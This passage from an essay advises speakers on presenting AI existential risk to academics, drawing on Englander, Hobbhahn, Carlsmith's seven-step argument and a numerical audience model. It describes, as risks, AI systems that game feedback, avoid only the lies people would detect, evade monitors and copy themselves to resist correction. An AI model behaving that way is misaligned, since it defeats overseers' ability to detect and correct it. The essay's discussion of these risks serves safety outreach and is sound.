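Only some of these academics want speakers to leave existential risk out. A speaker who agrees with *Nature*'s editorial, or with Gebru and Torres's account of where the idea comes from, would do so. But for a speaker who does fear extinction, leaving it out is a bad response to the charge of hidden motives, because a critic who suspects that "safety" conceals an ideology will feel vindicated on learning that the speaker withheld their main reason. It would be better to name the motive and the funder, and to rely on evidence that doesn't come from the same small community.

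A speaker can address the concern about exclusion in one sentence, by saying that other people do the same research for other reasons. To answer the complaint that existential risk distracts from present harms, she would have to give those harms separate time in the talk. Bender's supporters will notice if she mentions bias only as a step towards extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a reason to drop the percentage given for existential risk, or at least to call it a personal guess and say how widely other people's guesses differ.

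The Mila researchers show how much can depend on wording. One of them said he would have supported the 2023 statement if it had called extinction from AI "something that researchers need to consider". They were also open to a balanced presentation of short-, medium- and long-term risks, and they wanted speakers to define the scenario at the start. In their experience, people who began with an AI that has goals of its own would switch under questioning to a human organisation misusing AI, which is a different danger. A speaker could meet most of these requests in under a minute:

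> Some people study this problem mainly because of the faults that already hurt hospital patients. I also worry that we could lose control of a system that pursues its own goals. Nobody can calculate how likely that is, so I'll go through the argument in steps, and you can tell me which one fails.

This wouldn't satisfy Gebru and Torres, who object to any attempt to build such a system, but it would give someone like Ng a specific claim to dispute.

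## Does it work to start with technical problems and raise existential risk later?

The usual compromise is to start with a technical problem and raise existential risk later, which only works if the conversation gets that far. Many of Hobbhahn's conversations reached existential risk after about half an hour, though he also found it easier to wait until somebody asked. Both can be true if curious listeners usually ask within that time, but anyone who wants to copy him has to choose between planning when to raise the risk and waiting for the audience to ask.

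The argument may persuade people only gradually, even in a long conversation. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether people had eventually agreed that the risk was more than negligible, Hobbhahn answered, "Probably not in the first conversation." He thought several had found the argument interesting and come to see it as more plausible over time.

### Englander's method

Aryeh Englander of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory described a fuller version of the technical-first approach in *On presenting the case for AI risk* (2022). People kept telling him it was hard to make anyone care about the risk, which puzzled him because he hardly ever met resistance.

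Englander begins with problems in systems that engineers already use or soon will. One is specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions as written but not their purpose, like the cleaning robot that disables its own vision. He also covers harmful side effects, the difficulty of testing models and understanding their inner workings, hostile attacks, and organisations that cut corners to keep up with one another. These problems are hard to dismiss as speculation. Speakers can start even more directly with the AI incidents that companies and investigators documented in 2026, in which present-day systems acted outside the limits their developers set.

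Englander then extrapolates to stronger systems. Present failures happen partly because the systems and their surroundings are complex, and partly because a powerful optimiser finds solutions that its designers didn't foresee. More powerful optimisers in more complicated settings should therefore be more dangerous, possibly catastrophically so. He mentions this almost in passing at the end of his talks.

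Sometimes he immediately follows it with the arguments against worrying. He might say that some people think nobody would be stupid enough to deploy a very powerful system without proper safeguards. His listeners usually reject this themselves, with incredulous looks, jokes about films that ended badly, and examples of societies that failed to coordinate.

Englander lets the audience draw much of the conclusion themselves, and people often thought of existential risk before he mentioned it. A listener who works something out for herself has less reason to suspect a sales pitch. He also avoids philosophy and the long-term future unless they come up in conversation. *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk*, which is about outreach in general, gives a reason for this. A speaker can persuade people of only so many strange ideas, and should focus on convincing them that the risk is real rather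 than on moral claims about future generations.

Englander couldn't remember getting much pushback, even on the long-term risks, except when he opened with those risks or when listeners recognised the argument from elsewhere. Some of those who pushed back said they weren't interested because they weren't utilitarians, and others called the argument fear-mongering by people who read too much science fiction.

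Englander's audience may explain much of this success. They were mostly engineers working on military, space and public health systems, who already knew that nobody would deploy their work unless it was extremely reliable. He thought that ML researchers at a commercial startup might be much harder to persuade. University researchers may be too, since they can publish a method that works nine times out of ten. Also, his main aim was to get people to do more about the safety of present systems. Engineers who agreed with that had little reason to argue with one sentence about the distant future, so they may have stayed quiet out of politeness as much as agreement.

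### Agreement without action

A commenter on Englander's post had also found that most people accepted the case when it started with present systems. As far as the commenter could tell, none of them then did anything differently unless they were already involved in effective altruism. The commenter still saw some value in listeners being glad that others are working on the problem, because that is how a subject becomes mainstream. Englander, who like the commenter gave no numbers, replied that he had seen people become more interested in joining or promoting safety projects, and that building a culture of safety mattered more.

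Blunter descriptions of the danger don't seem to solve this problem. In a later review of his own post, Hobbhahn said he had since talked mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society. They found it intuitively scary that people were building something smarter than themselves without knowing how to control it. Yet he guessed that fewer than one in ten had begun to spread the message or meaningfully changed what they did. Those listeners weren't academics, but their inaction suggests that a technical opening isn't the main obstacle. Academics also have particular reasons not to act, such as the need to publish papers, and changing the opening doesn't remove them.

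Another commenter worried about moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done one good thing to feel entitled to skip another. An organisation that hears only about present problems might set up a safety team to work on algorithmic bias. That is a gain if it would otherwise have had no safety team, but the commenter would see it as a loss if the team took the place of one working on interpretability. Having any safety team might also make the organisation's leaders more comfortable taking large risks. Similarly, a university department could hire one specialist in medical imaging and decide that it had dealt with AI safety.

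Nobody in the thread offered evidence that this happens. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi can't settle it either, because they tested whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms, not the reverse. A speaker can reduce the danger by saying what would remain unsolved if the small problem were fixed. For example, a model that never misreads a scan could still pursue the wrong goal.

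The method also assumes that people drawn in by a near-term problem will later come to care about existential risk. A campaigner who spent about a year at a group that wants to pause AI development had expected this of the general public, but gave up on the idea when recruiting people through other concerns proved harder than expected. When the group shared its material with some 80,000 members of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, nobody took it up. ML researchers may respond differently, since they have a professional interest in why their models fail.

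### Why wouldn't someone fix it in time?

A commenter playing devil's advocate asked the most difficult question in the thread. Failures in present systems are expected in a young field, so why would they end up killing everyone "rather than getting fixed along the way"? Hobbhahn heard the same objection from academics, who told him people had fixed big problems before and would fix this one too.

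Englander said he raises this point himself. Many listeners reject it unprompted, and if they don't, he argues the matter after earning some credibility with the uncontroversial part. His answer explains when to give the argument, but not what the argument is. A listener who goes straight from a misbehaving robot to human extinction has skipped most of the reasoning, and may change her mind as soon as a colleague says that engineers will fix the problem.

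Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, supplies most of what is missing. He is concerned with AI systems that can make plans, act on them, and understand their own situation, including the people who might switch them off. In plain steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments will want such systems, because they could make money, help cure diseases or give an army an advantage.
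2. It is easier to make a system that works than one that works safely, just as it is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies reliably. Developers also train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so they can't simply look inside and check the goals.
3. Some systems will therefore have goals their developers didn't want, yet behave well enough in tests to be worth using.
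4. Developers will notice early failures and correct them, but may correct only the behaviour. Training that punishes lies can teach a system to avoid just the lies that people would detect.
5. More capable systems will be better at predicting what people would detect, so visible failures will become rarer whether or not the goals have improved.
6. Some developers will go ahead anyway, because they think the danger is small or because they fear a competitor will get there first.
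7. A system that has gained enough resources, perhaps by copying itself to other computers, can resist correction. People then can't learn from the failure and try again.

Engineers usually take a fall in reported faults as a sign of progress, so the fifth step needs the most explanation. An early system might make 100 attempts to get round its restrictions, of which its monitors catch 90. A later system that acts only when it expects to succeed might make 20 attempts, of which the monitors catch 2. Recorded incidents would fall by 98%, but successful attempts would rise from 10 to 18.

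Mild versions of the fourth step have already occurred. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes research in which people under time pressure gave feedback on an AI system's summaries of texts. They rewarded summaries that looked accurate on a quick read, and the system's new summaries often contained invented quotations that the raters took to be real.

The argument doesn't depend on anyone selling an obviously dangerous product. Carlsmith accepts that a company that can't stop its cleaning robots from killing cats will have trouble selling them, and that accidents are expensive. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly. He worries more about systems that are useful and behave well in every test. He compares them to imaginary chimpanzees, bred to be cleverer than people, that design vaccines in return for food. During a pandemic, governments would be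 under great pressure to use the chimpanzees, even if they knew the animals might one day seize power.

There are good reasons to expect people to fix the failures. Carlsmith himself thinks humanity might well correct them adequately, and that people may get better at detecting bad behaviour as systems get better at hiding it. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made an extremely rough guess of 90% that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most worried about the long-term future. His main reason was that AI would probably develop gradually, so researchers could correct systems as they went along. He expected them to solve safety problems properly instead of patching over them and redeploying. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that researchers are developing better tools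 for giving feedback, and that more feedback and more varied examples usually make systems generalise better. It also says there is little evidence on how likely a system would be to behave well only when watched.

Much therefore depends on how long people have between the first clear warnings and the arrival of systems they can't correct. A commenter on *The Problem*, an online case for the danger of an AI takeover, argued that several years with AI of roughly human ability would complicate the argument, since much more capable systems would then appear in a very different world. Chan and colleagues describe how the time could shrink if AI does most of the research on AI. Capabilities could then advance faster than society can respond, and people could lose the expertise needed to find and fix faults. A misaligned system might also corrupt the training of its successors. But Chan and colleagues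 accept that AI could speed up safety research as well.

People can also disagree about whether anyone would use the time well. On the LessWrong copy of *On presenting the case for AI risk*, one commenter expected companies and governments to do everything they could to control AI. Another replied that companies and governments hadn't done so with Covid, and believed that faster vaccine trials and better contact tracing could have ended the pandemic in three to five months. The first answered that nobody had ever monitored a pandemic more closely, and that humanity had survived it. Listeners can probably assess this disagreement better than one about the inner workings of future AI, so it makes a good subject for discussion after a talk.

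Carlsmith's steps end with people unable to correct a powerful system, and it takes a further argument to get from there to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Evidence of serious harm, or of a system's great skill at some task, doesn't explain this. The paper treats permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any realistic way to regain influence over their future, as a separate outcome. A speaker who can defend the seven steps but can't explain how everyone would die can therefore claim an existential risk without claiming extinction.

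### A hundred listeners

Whether it helps a speaker to delay the full argument about existential risk depends on how many people the technical opening keeps listening, and how many of them later hear that argument. No study has measured these numbers, so the ones in this example are invented.

A hundred academics come to a talk. If it opens with existential risk, 40 keep listening with an open mind, and 90% of those grasp the concern, meaning that they could explain afterwards what the speaker fears and why:

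100 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 36

If the talk opens with a technical problem, 80 keep listening. A share *q* of them hear the later part about existential risk, and again 90% of those grasp it:

100 × 0.8 × *q* × 0.9 = 72*q*

The two openings do equally well when 72*q* = 36, so *q* = 0.5. If the speaker never mentions the risk, 80 people keep listening and perhaps 10% of them, or 8 people, infer the concern on their own.

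| Presentation | Keep listening | Hear about existential risk | Grasp the concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-first | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| Technical-first, *q* = 1 | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Technical-first, *q* = 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 36 |
| Technical-first, *q* = 0.25 | 80 | 20 | 18 |
| Omission | 80 | 0 | 8 |

The break-even value of *q* is the ratio of the two audiences, 40/80, or 0.5. If a risk-first opening kept 60 people instead of 40, a technical-first speaker would need *q* to be at least 0.75. A speaker who delays therefore has to be more certain of reaching existential risk when a blunt opening would lose fewer people.

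The example leaves out two complications. First, some people who miss the later part may infer the concern anyway. If 10% do, the same share as when the talk omits the risk, the total is 8 + 64*q*, and the break-even value falls to about 0.44. Second, and more importantly, some of the people who would have stopped listening if extinction came up in the first minute will surely also stop if it comes up in the twelfth. If a quarter of those who hear the later part stop listening at that point, the total is only 54*q*, and the break-even value rises to about 0.67.

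It also matters what happens to people who keep listening without grasping the speaker's concern. At *q* = 0.25, the technical talk leaves 62 people in this position. They may be useful colleagues, or they may spend years thinking that AI safety is about better scanners.

### Talks, papers, courses and conversations

In a 15-minute talk, few people walk out, so *q* depends mostly on whether the speaker reaches existential risk before time runs out. A speaker who saves it for the last minute, and runs over half the time, has an average *q* of 0.5. In the example, that cancels the whole advantage of the technical opening. Mentioning existential risk in one sentence in the fourth minute, straight after the first result, would bring *q* close to 1. The talk is too short for all seven steps, but the speaker can explain why visible failures might disappear and show a link to the rest.

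Readers give up on papers much sooner, and many read only the abstract. If the only mention of existential risk is in the discussion section, *q* might be 0.1 or 0.2. Chan and colleagues mentioned the possible loss of control in their abstract and extinction only later, so someone who reads just the abstract still learns most of their concern. Authors also have to convince the people who select papers. Reviewers liked *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, but the chair once vetoed it as "too speculative".

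Students on a course come back the following week. Geoffrey Miller, who commented on Hobbhahn's post, taught a course that included two weeks of discussion on AI safety to more than 60 undergraduates, mostly psychology students. In that setting, *q* should be close to 1, but a blunt first lecture wouldn't lose many students either, because they need the credits. If both openings keep 95 students out of 100, the technical opening has no advantage in numbers. A teacher might still prefer it because the argument is easier to follow once students know how developers train a model.

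A private conversation gives the speaker the most control. She can watch for signs of interest, answer objections as they arise, and ask, "Do you want to know why this worries me?" But a listener at a conference may not have half an hour, and if they leave after ten minutes, before she raises existential risk, *q* for that conversation is zero.

Posters are worse, because visitors can read them without talking to anyone. Neil Crawford, who prepared a poster on AI for a meeting of the PPE Society, found that many academics looked at his posters but asked no questions. He decided to replace the term "biological anchors", which comes from AI forecasting and meant little to them. For visitors who don't ask questions, *q* depends entirely on what is printed on the poster. A presenter who plans to explain the risk in person should therefore also put it on the poster.

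### What the later part should say

The wording of the later part, on existential risk, affects how many people stay for it and how many understand it. Listeners need to hear how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe scenarios in which AI leads to the deaths of all or nearly all humans, mainly because people in policy debates kept asking "But how?" They sort the scenarios by who, if anyone, intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. A speaker who sticks to one of these scenarios gives the audience something specific to examine.

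The mechanism should also be explained in ordinary language. In *Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe*, the blogger Linch (2026) complains that many introductions are full of insider jargon and sound like science fiction, which he thinks is no longer necessary. His own attempt, *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, argues that companies are building AI that will surpass people at most important tasks, that many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world, and that nobody can specify those goals or verify what the systems will do. The fourth step is "This can all end very badly." A sceptical engineer would want to know why nobody fixes the problem before then.

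Another commenter on Hobbhahn's post, Karl von Wendt, preferred to talk about "uncontrollable AI" instead of misaligned AGI or superintelligence, especially in Germany and the rest of the European Union. Hobbhahn said he had made similar observations. The phrase avoids an argument about whether AGI is possible, although it also covers failures much smaller than an existential catastrophe. Hobbhahn also warned that most people will think a speaker is crazy for saying that powerful AI will arrive soon. The seven steps don't depend on when it arrives, so a speaker can leave dates out.

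A speaker should say how uncertain the danger is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than nuclear war. Hinton estimated 10% to 20%, but also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". A speaker who cites his estimate should include that remark. It also helps to say that the concern is about future systems, since the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found, according to Axios, that present systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control.

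A link to the listener's own research gives them a reason to stay and the knowledge to object. To people in reinforcement learning, Hobbhahn suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what someone wants by observing what they do. For those who worked on neural networks more generally, he suggested interpretability. He found that concrete options close to a person's current work were always the most helpful. To a researcher who studies how self-driving cars recognise pedestrians, a speaker might say:

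> When your detector misses people in fog, somebody notices and you retrain it. I worry about future systems that can tell which of their mistakes we would notice. If they avoided only those, the reports would stop and we'd think we had fixed the problem. That could end with people losing control for good, or even with extinction. I don't know how likely it is. Do you think we could still detect the other mistakes?

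This takes about half a minute and ends with a question the researcher is qualified to answer.

### Academics outside computer science

A misbehaving neural network is a less natural starting point for a historian or a biologist. Miller, who had found that the best framing depended on a listener's politics, worked mostly with behavioural and biological scientists. They became excited when they heard that AI should be "aligned with human values", because many of them study human values. A talk for researchers in fields like these can open with a familiar problem from their own discipline. An economist, for example, already knows that employees paid per item may neglect quality. The talk can move from there to a machine that raises its score at the expense of what its designers wanted.

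Miller also used science fiction. Most academics he met had formed their ideas of AI danger from films and television, so he found out which ones they liked and steered the conversation from there to alignment. But Englander was careful not to sound like a science fiction fan. Each approach may have suited its audience. An engineer may worry that colleagues won't take the subject seriously, while a psychologist talking about *Ex Machina* has no reputation in AI to protect.

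Miller's colleagues often didn't know what they could contribute. When they asked whether AI safety researchers would respect their expertise and want to work with them, he felt he had to answer "Probably not", because the field valued technical knowledge of machine learning so highly. Someone replying to his comment mentioned PIBBSS, a fellowship programme set up to bring researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. A speaker who interests a biologist in existential risk should be ready to suggest an opportunity like this, because the biologist is likely to ask next how they could help.
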